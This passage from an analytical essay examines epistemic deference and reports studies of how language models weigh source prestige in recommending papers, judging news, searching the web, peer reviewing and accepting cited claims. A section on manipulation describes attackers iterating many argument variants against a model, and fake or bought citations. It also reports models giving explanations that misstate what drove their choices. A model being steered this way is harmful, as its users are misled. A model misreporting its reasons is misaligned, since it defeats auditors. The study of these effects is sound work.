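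Lackey also objects that some policies would do better than the rats' policy, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong. Suppose that on a tenth of the questions the system can check the answer for itself, perhaps by redoing a calculation, and is right 99% of the time. If it trusts itself on those and the experts on the rest, its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 90.9%. But if it is mistaken about being able to check them, and is right only its usual 70% of the time, its overall accuracy falls to 88%. In this example, the system loses more by overrating itself than it gains by being right about its strengths. A system that doesn't know when it is reliable would do better to defer to the experts every time.

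### An expert who says something absurd

Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. In a passage Lackey quotes, she says the patient trusts their belief that nobody should take so many pills more than their belief that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor stops being an authority for them. Lackey replies that the patient can see the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what they already know about pills, which is the knowledge they were supposed to have set aside.

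The reply is strong because Zagzebski's account also requires content-independence. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that if the authority had believed something else, I would have had reason to believe that instead. If my reason to believe the authority doesn't depend on what the authority says, it is hard to see how 4,000 pills could make a difference.

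Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, tries to rescue the view by requiring laypeople to set aside only their reasons from the expert's own field. Patients should set aside their amateur pharmacology, but they can still reject an instruction to take 4,000 pills an hour, because arithmetic shows that this is more than one a second. According to Jäger, Grundmann also allows a layperson to doubt a claim after noticing that other authorities disagree, that the expert has made a logical mistake, or that the claim has false consequences in another field. An AI system can check for all of these, often better than a patient could.

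Grundmann also warns that some absurd-sounding claims are true. If a rope that fits tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, most people think the gap between rope and ground would be close to zero, but it would be 1.9 metres all the way around. A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so an extra 12 metres of rope adds 12 ÷ 2π = 1.9 metres to the radius, whatever the size of the Earth. Someone who rejected every expert claim that sounded absurd would reject this one too.

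Whether a claim seems absurd to a language model depends on its training text. A model trained only on text from before the RECOVERY trial might have taken the finding that dexamethasone saved lives for a mistake. A surprising claim is therefore a reason for the system to check more carefully, but it should overrule the expert only if it finds a definite flaw, such as an arithmetic error. The expert's credentials shouldn't outweigh such a flaw.

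### Two experts who disagree

Replacement gives even less guidance when two authorities contradict each other. A person can't adopt both beliefs, and Lackey points out that choosing the better-supported one would mean weighing evidence, which replacement forbids. Zagzebski accepts that degrees of authority matter when authorities compete. But a system that compares degrees of authority is already doing much of what Lackey recommends.

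Lackey's own advice for choosing between experts is less convincing for an AI system. She says that people who can't tell which expert is right can still tell which one explains things more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. Those are good qualities in a hospital's ethics consultant, who helps families think through decisions, but they are poor evidence about whether a drug works, and a language model can imitate all of them in text. Goldman's questions about independence, interests and past records are harder to satisfy with good writing.

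A disagreement may also arise because each side has information the other lacks. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully worked out a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called it nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, which was probably wise, but Jäger notes that he may have had good reasons that the instructor hadn't considered. An AI system is often in a worse position than Bocheński, who could ask why. It usually has only the expert's finished document and can't put its objection to anyone. If the document doesn't address a specific objection, the system has less reason to assume that the expert has already dealt with it.

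### Are credentials harder to fake than arguments?

Someone who wants an AI system to recommend a useless supplement can write a persuasive argument for it in minutes. Getting a trial of the supplement into a good journal would take much longer and cost far more. Credentials might therefore protect a system from manipulation even if they are weak evidence of which of two honest researchers is right.

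Suppose that 80% of honest health claims come with a persuasive argument, and that only 20% of dishonest ones did when writing such an argument took skill and time. A persuasive argument then had a likelihood ratio of 4. If language models raise that 20% to 80%, the ratio falls to 1, and the system can learn nothing about a claim's honesty from how persuasive its argument is. Suppose also that 20% of honest claims have appeared in a properly reviewed journal, compared with 1% of dishonest ones. Publication then has a likelihood ratio of 20.

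An attacker can also practise on a model, trying hundreds of versions of an argument in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a journal's reviewers. If a model rejects 99% of bad arguments, and each new version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, somebody who tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The same version may then work on everyone who uses that model.

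An AI system usually sees only text that mentions a publication, and anyone can type "published in The Lancet." If honest and dishonest claims are equally likely to include such a statement, say 20% of the time, then the statement is not evidence for the claim. To rely on the publication, the system has to look the paper up on the journal's own site or in a reliable index. It also has to read what it finds, because a manipulator can cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Both checks are much easier than judging a clever argument about biochemistry.

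Looking the paper up doesn't help if the manipulator has bought a real publication. Paper mills and predatory journals make that easy, so a verified paper in an unknown journal offers little protection. The manipulator may also be a person with excellent credentials. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey later raised this as a further objection to replacement. Experts who mean harm have the most power over people who have set aside their own reasons for doubt.

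The argument from manipulation is sound for credentials that are hard to get and that the system has verified. It justifies trusting a paper in an established journal much more than an anonymous web page. It gives almost no reason to trust a very famous journal more than a respectable one, since a fraudster would struggle to get a fake trial past careful reviewers at either.

### Unfair treatment of authors

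Trusting credentials too much can harm people who had good evidence and no one to vouch for them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Fricker's main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth.

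Trusting a preprint slightly less because preprints have a slightly worse record isn't an injustice of this kind, since the lower trust is based on evidence. Trusting it less because its author works at an unknown university in a poor country could be, if the university's name isn't evidence of whether the work is right. The two are hard to separate in practice because access to famous venues depends partly on money. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) describe earlier work on the fees that many journals charge authors. If high fees keep researchers from the Global South out of recognized journals, and readers treat journal rankings as signs of credibility, those researchers lose credibility for reasons unrelated to their work.

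Philosophers disagree about whether giving someone too much credibility is also an injustice. Fricker thought it normally isn't, because people don't usually suffer from being believed too readily. José Medina objected that credibility is comparative, so trusting one person too much can mean trusting another too little. For example, the jury in Robinson's trial could not believe his accusers without disbelieving him.

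For an AI system, the answer depends on whether it is recommending sources or judging claims. If it recommends five papers, giving a famous author an undeserved place takes that place from someone else, so Medina is right about recommendations. When it judges claims, overrating one usually takes nothing from another, because it can give two unrelated findings a 90% chance each. The exception is when the findings conflict, as they did over steroids, because more confidence in one side means less in the other.

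### The Matthew effect

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the *Matthew effect*, after a line in Matthew's Gospel that those who have will be given more. AlDahoul and colleagues cite later research finding that early funding success can lead to further advantages that don't depend on demonstrated merit, and that language models in simulated peer review may favor elite institutions and prominent authors.

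An AI system could make the effect stronger because it can make the same choice every time. Suppose two equally good papers have 10 and 5 citations, and new readers add 50 more. If readers cite the papers in proportion to their existing citations, the totals become about 43 and 22, and the ratio stays at about two to one. If every reader follows a system that always recommends the more cited paper, the totals become 60 and 5. The next version of the system may then treat the 60 citations as a sign of quality, although the earlier version caused most of them.

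This is bad for the second paper's authors, and it also makes citations less useful as evidence. Citations can indicate quality only while readers choose papers for their own reasons. When the system's recommendations drive the citations, the new ones add no evidence, like the guru's followers in Goldman's proof.

### One model advising millions

Shared mistakes are a danger whenever many people rely on the same adviser. If 1,000 doctors each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a treatment, about 100 will be wrong, and a patient who gets bad advice from one can find out by asking another. If all 1,000 instead ask the same AI system, which is wrong on 10% of questions, the average number of wrong doctors is still 100, but now all of them are wrong on one question in ten and none are wrong on the rest. When all of them are wrong, a second opinion is worthless, and no doctor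 with a different view is left to notice the problem.

An AI system can repeat a mistake to all its users whether or not it defers to prestigious sources. A model that judged every paper purely on its content would repeat its own misreadings, so this risk applies just as much to ignoring sources as to deferring to them, though people sometimes cite it only against deference. Deference does make models from different companies more likely to share mistakes. These models may otherwise have different weaknesses, which gives some protection to a user who consults two of them. If all the models defer to the same few journals, they will all be wrong together when one of those journals publishes something like the hydroxychloroquine paper.

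Experts who work separately can catch mistakes that copies of a single model would all repeat. A system that considers what many independent researchers think will share fewer errors with its copies than one that relies only on its own reading. This benefit depends on the researchers' independence, which a journal's fame does not indicate.

### People whom credentials protect

Ignoring credentials also harms people. Hardwig gives the example of someone who learns from a cancer researcher that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. Many people have confidently promoted laetrile, and a patient who asks an AI system about it may be unable to check the answer. If the system gives a promoter's long, fluent argument as much weight as the researchers' view, the patient may delay effective treatment. People with the least education and the worst access to a doctor are at greatest risk.

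Fricker's idea of injustice requires the system to give the promoter and the researcher the credibility each deserves, rather than treat them alike. A promoter who has been wrong for years deserves very little, far less than an unknown researcher with a sound trial. A system that judged only by credentials would fail that researcher and the patients the trial could help. In the summer of 2020, a system that ignored preprints would have missed the dexamethasone trial for almost four weeks, while one that believed any impressive preprint would have recommended ivermectin.

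## How models choose between sources

A language model often chooses differently when the same document carries a different source's name. Researchers have found this with research papers, news articles and web pages, in almost every model they tested. The effect is probably smaller than the most striking figure, because part of that figure is random variation. Choosing the better-known source can also be reasonable, because a model usually sees only an abstract or a short extract and has to guess at the quality of the rest.

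### The label swap test

Models might choose papers from famous venues because those papers are better or more relevant to the question. To find out whether the name itself matters, researchers use a *label swap test*, in which they keep the content fixed, change only the stated source, and record whether the model's answer changes. Economists study hiring discrimination in a similar way, by varying the names on résumés. Models are easier to test repeatedly, since an employer would notice receiving the same résumé many times.

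For a document with content c and two possible labels, s and s′, the test measures

effect of the label = P(chosen | s, c) − P(chosen | s′, c)

A label swap test measures changes in a model's choices, and a tiny difference in confidence can rightly decide a choice. Suppose two papers answer a question equally well, and 61% of papers from one venue hold up, compared with 60% from the other. A system that can recommend only one paper should always pick the one from the first venue. Swapping the labels would then change its choice every time, even though it trusts the two venues almost equally. The test can therefore prove that a label matters, but proving credentialism also requires some idea of how closely matched the documents were and how good each source's record is.

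The test needs several precautions. Most models answer with some randomness, so researchers should also run the *unchanged* version twice. If a model picks paper i with probability pᵢ, two identical runs give different answers with probability

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If a model picks one paper 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs will produce different choices 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 18% of the time. Models also tend to favor certain positions in a list, so researchers have to control the order in which sources appear.

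Finally, the model may recognize the document. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found that GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten papers they planned to use, so they had to alter the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

### Picking one paper out of ten

Jinadu and colleagues gave eight models 250 questions on 25 computer science topics, such as which real-time object detection methods are best. Each question came with ten papers: three with high prestige, three with medium prestige, two with low prestige and two recent ones. The model saw each paper's title, abstract and authority metadata, then picked one paper and gave a short reason.

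The researchers then showed the same papers again, but swapped the metadata of high- and low-prestige ones. In one case, they swapped the metadata of a paper with 767 citations from NAACL, a leading conference on language technology, and a paper with 60 citations from a much less prominent engineering venue. In a separate "boosted" version, they gave middling papers famous venues and institutions, higher h-indices and three to five times as many citations.

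Swapping changed 39.2% of the choices, and boosting changed 21.7%.

| Model | Choices changed by swapping | Choices changed by boosting | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 points |
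| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 points |

The top three are large commercial models, which their makers have since replaced with newer ones. The other five are small models that anyone can download. The commercial models changed their choices least, even though Jinadu and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning.

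To find out which labels mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which all ten papers had the same title and abstract, so that only the metadata differed. The venue got the largest weight (0.35), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), the citation count (0.14) and the institution (0.03). Jinadu and colleagues call the venue the dominant signal, but the two h-index measures together outweigh it. The pilot used only three of the small models, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.4 would weight the signals the same way. The five signals together explained little of which card the models picked (a pseudo-R² of 0.033, where 0 means no better than ignoring them), although nothing else about the papers differed. List position and chance presumably account for much of the rest.

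### How much of the change was chance?

The 39.2% figure has no baseline. Jinadu and colleagues ran each version once, at the default settings, and neither the paper nor its appendices report how often a model changes its choice when given the same list twice. They tested whether the rate was above zero, but randomness alone would put it above zero.

The paper's other results allow a rough estimate of how much swapping matters beyond chance. Random variation should add about as much to the boosted runs as to the swapped ones. If so, chance changed at most 21.7% of choices, and swapping changed at least another 17.5%. For DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation gives swapping a minimum of only 6.5 percentage points, so most of the model's apparent sensitivity to prestige could be noise.

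The share of choices that went to high-prestige papers is better evidence of the labels' effect. It fell from 52.1% with the real labels to 32.5% after the swap. Randomness in individual choices wouldn't cause such a large shift away from one group of papers, so the labels must have changed at least about 20% of choices, roughly half the headline figure.

The same data show that content mattered too. With the real labels, models chose each high-prestige paper about three times as often as each low-prestige one (17% against 6%). Swapping the labels would have reversed that ratio if only labels mattered, and left it unchanged if only content did. Instead, the swap made the rates nearly equal, at about 11% and 10%, so the labels seem to have influenced the models roughly as much as the titles and abstracts did.

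It is less clear that models actively seek out prestige. Only 40.9% of the changes after swapping went to a paper with a higher prestige score, compared with 68.2% after boosting. What these percentages mean depends on how one scores the paper that the model abandoned, which Jinadu and colleagues leave unclear:

- If the abandoned paper keeps its old score, a model that started with the most prestigious paper has nothing higher to move to, so 40.9% is unsurprising. But random moves to boosted papers would then count as upward, which inflates the 68.2%.
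- If it gets the score of its new label, the 68.2% is good evidence of attraction. But the 40.9% is puzzling, since a model that leaves a paper with a newly poor label should usually end up higher.

Models chose the boosted papers themselves only slightly more often than chance, 27.1% of the time against an expected 25.6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance, and only Qwen 2.5 chose them much more often. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The text describes one boosted paper per list of ten, which would make chance 10%, not 25.6%. The boosted papers are supposed to be middling ones, yet all the middling papers together received only 22.8% of choices in these runs, less than the 27.1% reported for the boosted papers alone. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the boosted result is weak evidence in either direction.

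### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The 39.2% is an average over three sets of instructions. The neutral instructions were to choose the paper that best addresses the question. The mild ones were to disregard author fame, institutional prestige, h-indices and citation counts. The strong ones were to ignore all signs of prestige, including named venues, and judge only the abstract.

| Instruction | Choices changed by swapping | Answers that mention prestige |
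| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The mild instruction did not mention the venue, the signal with the most weight in the pilot. That could explain why the instruction had so little effect. It might also explain why, unexpectedly, the three commercial models changed their choices slightly *more* often under the mild instruction (by 2.4 to 4.8 points). A model that ignores h-indices and citations but is still given the name "NeurIPS" may rely on that name more. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the increase is statistically significant only when the three models are pooled. A fair test would add "venue" to the mild instruction and change nothing else.

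Jinadu and colleagues emphasize that the strong instruction reduced talk of prestige much more than it reduced the effect of prestige, which they call a say-do gap. Some of this gap may be noise. The instructions barely affected how often boosting changed a choice (21.8% under the neutral version, 21.0% under the strong one), and the researchers conclude that instructions don't protect a model against inflated credentials. But if most of those changes were random, no instruction about prestige could have removed them. Subtracting about 21 points of noise from each rate leaves an effect of roughly 22 points under the neutral instruction and 10 under the strong one. By that estimate, the strong instruction removed more than half of the effect and three quarters of the mentions of prestige, which leaves a much smaller gap.

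The models' explanations were a poor guide to how they chose between sources. GPT-5.4 mentioned prestige in only 8.3% of its answers. Across all the models, fewer than 3% of the mentions of prestige concerned the venue. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have concluded that venues hardly matter.

Under the strong instruction, the models were wrong to use the labels, however informative the labels are, because the user had ruled them out. The neutral case is harder to judge. Many of the questions ask for the "best" or "most reliable" methods, and nearly every abstract claims that its method works well. A selective conference might have filtered out some of the methods that don't, although replications in psychology and the other social sciences don't show how informative a computer science conference's name is. A modest effect under the neutral instruction could therefore reflect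 a reasonable guess about the parts of the paper that the model couldn't see. Even allowing for a great deal of noise, it is harder to justify Llama 3.1 changing 73.6% of its choices under that instruction.

### Venues that suit the subject

Khan and colleagues found that models' preference for a famous medical journal depends on the paper's subject. They took recent preprints and had ChatGPT write two paraphrases of each title and abstract. They attached a different venue to each paraphrase and asked models which one belonged on the reading list for a university seminar. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision.

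It makes sense for the models to consider whether a venue suits a paper's subject, because reviewers at a medical journal are more likely to find mistakes in a drug trial than in an image-recognition algorithm. But the models did not always judge this well. For papers on computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist workshop on machine translation.

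The preferences were also weaker when the models had something to read. When GPT-4.1 Mini was asked which of two venues publishes better papers, some venues won nearly every comparison and others almost none, and the share of comparisons won had a standard deviation of 29 points. The standard deviation was 14 points when the model chose between papers. Calibrated trust in sources should weaken in this way, because a venue's name adds less information once the content is visible. The difference also means that asking a model which journals it trusts will exaggerate how much their names affect its recommendations.

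In some tests, Khan and colleagues replaced the venue's name with its h5-index, and models consistently preferred the higher number. The paper calls such preferences rational, but a model could be consistently wrong if citation measures don't predict which findings hold up, and in psychology they hardly do.

Some of the models' other preferences are mistakes no matter how much a source should count. They treated a news outlet described as "K years old" differently from one "established in year Y", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the name, but in only 53% when it saw the organization's X handle. Handles are easy to imitate, so some caution might be justified, but the model probably didn't recognize this one. A fraudster could exploit the same weakness with a handle that looks familiar. Anyone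 can detect such errors, without knowing an outlet's record, by describing the same source in two ways and comparing the answers.

### News outlets

Khan and colleagues ran another label swap test with real news. The website AllSides collects articles on the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each of 3,855 events, the researchers gave a model one article of each kind and asked it to choose the one that best met journalistic standards. They hid the outlets' names in one version of the test, showed them in another, and swapped them between articles in several others.

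Most of the larger models favored articles labeled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, even when the text came from a right-leaning one. Smaller models chose more evenly. The names alone explain part of the political slant that earlier researchers had found in models' news recommendations. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Dai and colleagues, whose audit of the news citations that models generate concluded that the media source matters more than the content.

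Trusting some outlets more than others is reasonable in principle. A reader can't tell from a news story whether the reporter called a second witness, and an outlet that often has to print corrections may deserve less trust than one that rarely does. But an outlet's political leaning doesn't show how accurate it is, and none of these tests compared the models' preferences with how often each outlet gets its facts wrong, so the preferences could fairly reflect the outlets' records or repeat what people online say about them.

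How often an outlet is mentioned alongside journalistic standards in training text does not by itself explain how much models trust it. Khan and colleagues counted the documents in ten large collections of training text that contain both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many of these documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. The count doesn't separate praise from criticism, so what people write about an outlet may still matter a great deal.

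Asking the models not to be swayed by their preconceptions about news sources made little difference, and sometimes strengthened the preference. A more specific instruction worked much better in a separate test with sellers on Amazon, where asking GPT-4.1 Nano to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. The strong instruction in Jinadu and colleagues' study was also specific, since it listed what to ignore and what to judge. A list of things to look at may limit the effect of names better than a general warning against bias.

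### Searching the live web

The models in these experiments all received a ready-made set of documents, but Song and colleagues let 12 models do their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers. They used 4,822 requests, including 2,536 for papers. For each result, the model saw a title, an extract and a web address. "Source" here means the website, so a paper on arXiv counts as coming from arXiv even if a journal later published it.

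Because real search results differ in quality, the researchers broke each request into requirements, such as that a study generates sign-language poses and uses a particular kind of neural network. Another model, which wasn't given the website's name or address, judged which requirements each result met. Two results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements formed a *matched pair*. The researchers then rotated the list so that each result appeared once in every position, and compared how often the model being tested selected each member of the pair from the same position.

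Some websites face tougher competition than others, so Song and colleagues fitted a model like the ones used to rate chess players. It gives each website a rating β, with the average website at 0, and turns the rating into a preference score:

score = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

The number ν accounts for ties, in which the model selects both results or neither. If e^β is 2, the website wins twice as often as it loses against an average one. If ν is 4, a value made up for this example, the website's score would be 1 ÷ 8.7, or about 0.12, which means a model would select its results 12 percentage points more often than equally good results from an average website.

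| Website (searches for papers) | Lowest and highest score among the 12 models |
| --- | --- |
| ACL Anthology (papers on language technology) | +16 to +47 |
| arXiv | +16 to +34 |
| MDPI (publisher) | +7 to +24 |
| Springer (publisher) | +6 to +25 |
| ScienceDirect (publisher's platform) | −1 to +18 |
| Medium (blogs) | −26 to −5 |
| YouTube | −34 to −10 |
| Reddit | −38 to −21 |

All 12 models preferred arXiv to ScienceDirect, which mostly carries peer-reviewed journal articles, so they don't avoid preprints as such, at least for requests like those in the study. The sample requests concern machine learning, where researchers post much of their work on arXiv. The models also treated MDPI, a publisher with a mixed reputation among researchers, much like Springer. They seem to separate research papers from blogs and forums more than they rank one publisher above another.

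Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a preferred website and the better one from a website the model avoided, the typical model took the worse result 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% of the time when there was no clear preference between them.

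The large contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the researchers classified websites as preferred or avoided by the same models' choices in the same runs. If arXiv's pages have another advantage, such as a clearer extract, it will affect both the classification and the 68%.

The list of requirements also omitted an important one in searches for papers. Song and colleagues told the model that extracted the requirements never to write "is a paper", because they assumed every result would be one. A Reddit thread about a method could therefore meet as many requirements as the paper that introduced the method, or even one more, although someone who asked for a paper would want the paper. Some of the "worse" choices in scholarly search were probably correct, and the low scores for Medium, YouTube and Reddit may partly reflect such choices.

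A label swap test comes closer to isolating the effect of a website's name. The researchers took matched pairs of results, one from a preferred website and one from an avoided website, and removed website names from the text. They showed each pair four times, once in each order with the real addresses and once in each order with the addresses swapped. This design avoids the main problem with Jinadu and colleagues' figure because randomness can't produce a consistent difference.

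In searches for papers, models chose a result 8.8 to 21.4 points more often when it had the preferred address. Llama 4 Maverick, at the top of that range, chose the result with the preferred address 60.7% of the time and the other result 39.3%. The effect was larger for shopping, where it reached 64.7 points. These effects are moderate for a forced choice between two results that look equally good. In such a choice, even a small difference in reliability could justify picking the same website every time. The address also indicates the type of document, since a page on arxiv.org is probably a paper and a page on medium.com is probably a blog post.

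There is some evidence that the models' preferences reflect real differences between websites. Among the websites that appeared most often in searches for papers, those whose results met more of the users' requirements tended to have higher preference scores (a correlation of 0.68). But in a matched pair, both results already meet the same requirements. A model that favors one because its website usually meets them counts the same evidence twice, unless the extract leaves out something that the website's record can help the model guess. Further experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that missing details and training both contribute to the preference.

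Models from different companies mostly agreed. For 10 of the 12 most common websites across the three kinds of search, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. Jinadu and colleagues also found that the three commercial models chose the same paper in 61% to 63% of cases, compared with an average of 44% for all pairs of models. A user who asks another company's model for a second opinion will therefore often get a recommendation shaped by the same preferences.

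### Models as peer reviewers

Unlike a recommendation, which compares documents, a peer review judges one at a time. Howell and colleagues tested whether an author's university affects this kind of judgment in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They collected its responses between December 2024 and February 2025, so their results come from a model that is now several generations old.

The model played an editor and a specialist reviewer for ten papers recently published in *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. The researchers combined 40 invented author names with four real universities: Harvard, Stanford, and a much less prestigious public university in the same state as each. They repeated every combination 50 times to average out randomness, gathering 402,500 responses.

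Attributing a paper to a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. The reviewer recommended rejection 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%, a barely statistically significant increase. The editor's chance of rejecting the paper without review barely changed. Women at the less prestigious universities fared somewhat worse than men there, and this difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

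These effects are small, but the papers had already passed review at a demanding journal, so few were at risk of rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for borderline papers, though they didn't test this. Their prediction is plausible because even a small effect could sway an undecided reviewer.

The researchers argue that the penalty for manuscripts from less prestigious universities must be bias, because the manuscripts were otherwise identical and the university therefore carried no information about them. That doesn't follow, because the model saw one manuscript at a time and couldn't know that the researchers had invented the author. If real papers from Harvard turned out to be right slightly more often than similar-looking papers from elsewhere, a calibrated reviewer would give them slightly higher marks, and would do the same in this experiment. Whether a 1% difference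 is too large depends on how reliable such papers are, which the study didn't measure.

Howell and colleagues have evidence that models get some facts about universities wrong. They asked a different model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, far more often to people at the prestigious universities, but in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. A model that gets this backwards may also be wrong about what a university's name implies about a paper.

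In the simulated peer review, the university was the only clear sign of an author's standing, and models penalized a modest one. In Jinadu and colleagues' pilot, the institution had almost no weight, but the models could also see the venue, citations and author h-indices, which contain much of the same information. Both results are what we would expect if models use an institution mainly as a stand-in for other signs of prestige.

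The practical answer for journals is to hide the author's name and university from the model, which also protects authors from unfair penalties. Howell and colleagues think this will work better than with human reviewers, because a model has only the text it is given. But this may not be enough, since GPT-4o-mini recognized more than half of the papers they used before they altered the titles and abstracts.

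### References from memory

A model that writes a reference list without searching works without source labels, but prestige can still affect what it recalls. Jinadu and colleagues cite a study by Algaba and colleagues (2025), which found that the references models generate follow human citation habits but favor highly cited papers even more. They also cite work by Barolo and colleagues, in which models asked to name leading physicists favored senior, highly cited researchers.

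A model's preference for highly cited papers may have little to do with trust. A paper with 10,000 citations appears in thousands of reference lists, so its title may appear in the training data many times, while an obscure paper's title may appear once or never. The famous paper is usually a good answer for someone who wants the standard reference on a topic, but it can be a bad one for someone who wants to know whether a finding has held up, because a failed replication is newer and has fewer citations. Telling the model to ignore prestige wouldn't help much, since it can't recommend a paper it doesn't recall, but letting it search would help.

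## How sources change what models accept as true

A model can recommend a famous paper without accepting its claims. When researchers ask models to judge claims, the effect of a source depends heavily on how the prompt describes the source. Models often give up a right answer for a wrong one credited to an expert. But in the largest test of journal names, a prestigious journal had almost the same effect on models as an obscure one.

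### Why choice and belief need separate tests

A test that records only a model's choices can exaggerate a source's effect, because a one-point difference in confidence may be enough to decide the choice every time. It can also hide an effect. Suppose a less famous journal's name lowers a model's confidence in a trial from 80% to 60%. If no other paper on the list answers the user's question, the model will recommend the trial anyway, and the test will miss the drop in confidence.

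A belief test is a label swap test that records whether the model accepts a claim rather than whether it picks a document. Researchers can measure the label's effect from the probabilities the model gives, or from how often it changes its answer to a question with a known solution.

Asking a model which sources it trusts can't replace either test. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models' answers expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms, but the models usually chose the algorithm when they had to bet on one of the two.

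### Claims with real and fabricated citations

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each prompt pairs a true or false claim with a real or fabricated citation that gives an author, a venue and a year. Each of the four combinations has about 55,000 prompts. For comparison, the tested models also saw every claim without a citation. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer contained a hallucination, meaning a false or invented statement.

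Fabricated citations raised the error rate on *true* claims in all seven models, by 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and by as much as 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations raised it in six. For GPT 5.4 mini, the increase was 19.6 points with a fabricated citation and 15.6 with a real one, so most of the increase came from adding any citation, real or fabricated.

Fabricated citations lowered errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. These results don't fit well with Khurana and colleagues' description of the effect of citations as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. They suggest that a citation may make these models examine a claim more closely, but that should also reduce errors on true claims. More errors on true claims and fewer on false ones is what we would expect if the citation made the models slightly more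 likely to reject any claim, which is the opposite of deference. Claude's result is uncertain. If the researchers measured its 6.5-point drop from its overall error rate without citations (24.7%) and not from its rate on false claims (17.0%), there was no real drop. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim.

Other evidence suggests that naming a source can weaken a claim. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) replaced "learned" with "someone said" before the same information. Models then adjusted their probabilities less, and more often in the wrong direction.

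To test the effect of prestige, Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four tiers, mostly using published journal rankings. Among fabricated citations, the tiers with the highest and lowest error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and no model's error rate rose or fell steadily with prestige. The venue's subject could matter much more. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7.0% of legal claims when the cited venue was also in law, and on 35.7% when it was in another field.

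The paper's comparison of prestige tiers may miss an effect on belief because it appears to average errors over true and false claims. If a famous journal raised a model's acceptance rate by 5 percentage points for every kind of claim, the model's error rate would fall by 5 points on true claims and rise by 5 points on false ones, and the average would not change. Separate error rates for true and false claims would show whether prestige affects belief.

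The judge, Qwen3-8B, is another weak point. Two researchers labeled 1,500 answers to check its judgments, and the paper reports good agreement (kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). But the judge answered only yes or no, so it could have counted both an answer that denied a true claim and one that accepted the claim but invented details about the cited paper. Its input also included information about each citation, which may have made it stricter when the citation was fabricated.

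"Real" means only that the cited publication exists. Half the citations came from a different field than the claim, so many of them could not have supported it. The general knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic citations, so Khurana and colleagues borrowed real ones from the other three fields. For these claims, comparing real and fabricated citations is therefore weak evidence of whether models can tell good support from bad. Models also had their highest error rates for true claims with fabricated citations in general knowledge, up to 78%. Some of these errors may have been reasonable, since a medical journal is an odd source for an encyclopedia fact.

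### Endorsements from experts

Expertise has a much larger effect when the prompt states it outright. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that a person with one of four levels of expertise thought the answer was, for example, B. They tested 11 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The clearest results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without the added line.

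| Who endorsed the answer | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points | −12.7 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points | +11.6 points |
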